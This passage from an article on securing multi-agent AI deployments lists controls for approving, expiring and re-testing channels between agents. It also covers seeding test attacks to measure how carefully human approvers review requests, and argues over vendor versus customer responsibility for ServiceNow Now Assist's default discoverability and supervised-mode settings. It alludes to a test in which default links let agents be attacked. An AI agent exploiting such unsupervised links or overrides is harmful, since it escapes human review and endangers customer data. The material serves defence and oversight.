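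1. Start every new agent with no channels. Whoever wants one states its purpose, and a reviewer recalculates the expected loss for the whole system.
2. Give each approved channel an owner and an expiry date, so that it closes unless someone renews it.
3. After a model change, repeat the attacks and the ordinary tasks. A more resistant model may make a safeguard unnecessary, and a more capable one may no longer need the channel.
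4. After every update or newly published agent, compare the live links with the approved list. In Now Assist, this means checking teams, the "discoverable" switch and the property that overrides supervised mode.
5. Remove the permissions of agents that no longer run, along with the regular review of unneeded functions under NIST's CM-7.

Approvers need checking as well. Singapore's framework suggests tracking how often they reject requests and how long they take, because very few rejections or very quick answers may mean that they approve without reading. But at a help desk where attacks are rare, a careful approver would also reject very few requests. Planting harmless test attacks among the requests gives a more direct measure of how many attacks approvers catch. If they stop 18 of 20, they probably stop between 70 and 97 per cent overall, well above the 50 per cent that the help desk's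 direct channel needs.

### Who answers for a default

Default settings linked the agents in Costello's test. ServiceNow clarified its documentation, which in practice left customers to find and change those settings. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners put responsibility on both sides, in advice quoted by Biometric Update that "developers, vendors and operators" should build layered defences.

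Vendors can reasonably be held responsible for defaults. ServiceNow can change a default for every customer at once, whereas a customer may not know that a link exists. But only the customer knows what its tickets contain and how much harm a wrong edit would do, so it has to decide whether a particular link is worth keeping. A safer default would leave agents unlinked until the customer made that decision, though this would be less convenient for customers who want the links.

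Until vendors work that way, a customer should assume it will bear the loss. Singapore's framework recommends settling security obligations in contracts with model developers, platform providers and tool hosts, and reconsidering the deployment if the gaps are too large. For a multi-agent product, the customer could ask the vendor to give notice before changing any default, keep new agents undiscoverable until someone switches them on, and provide a way to export the current list of links.
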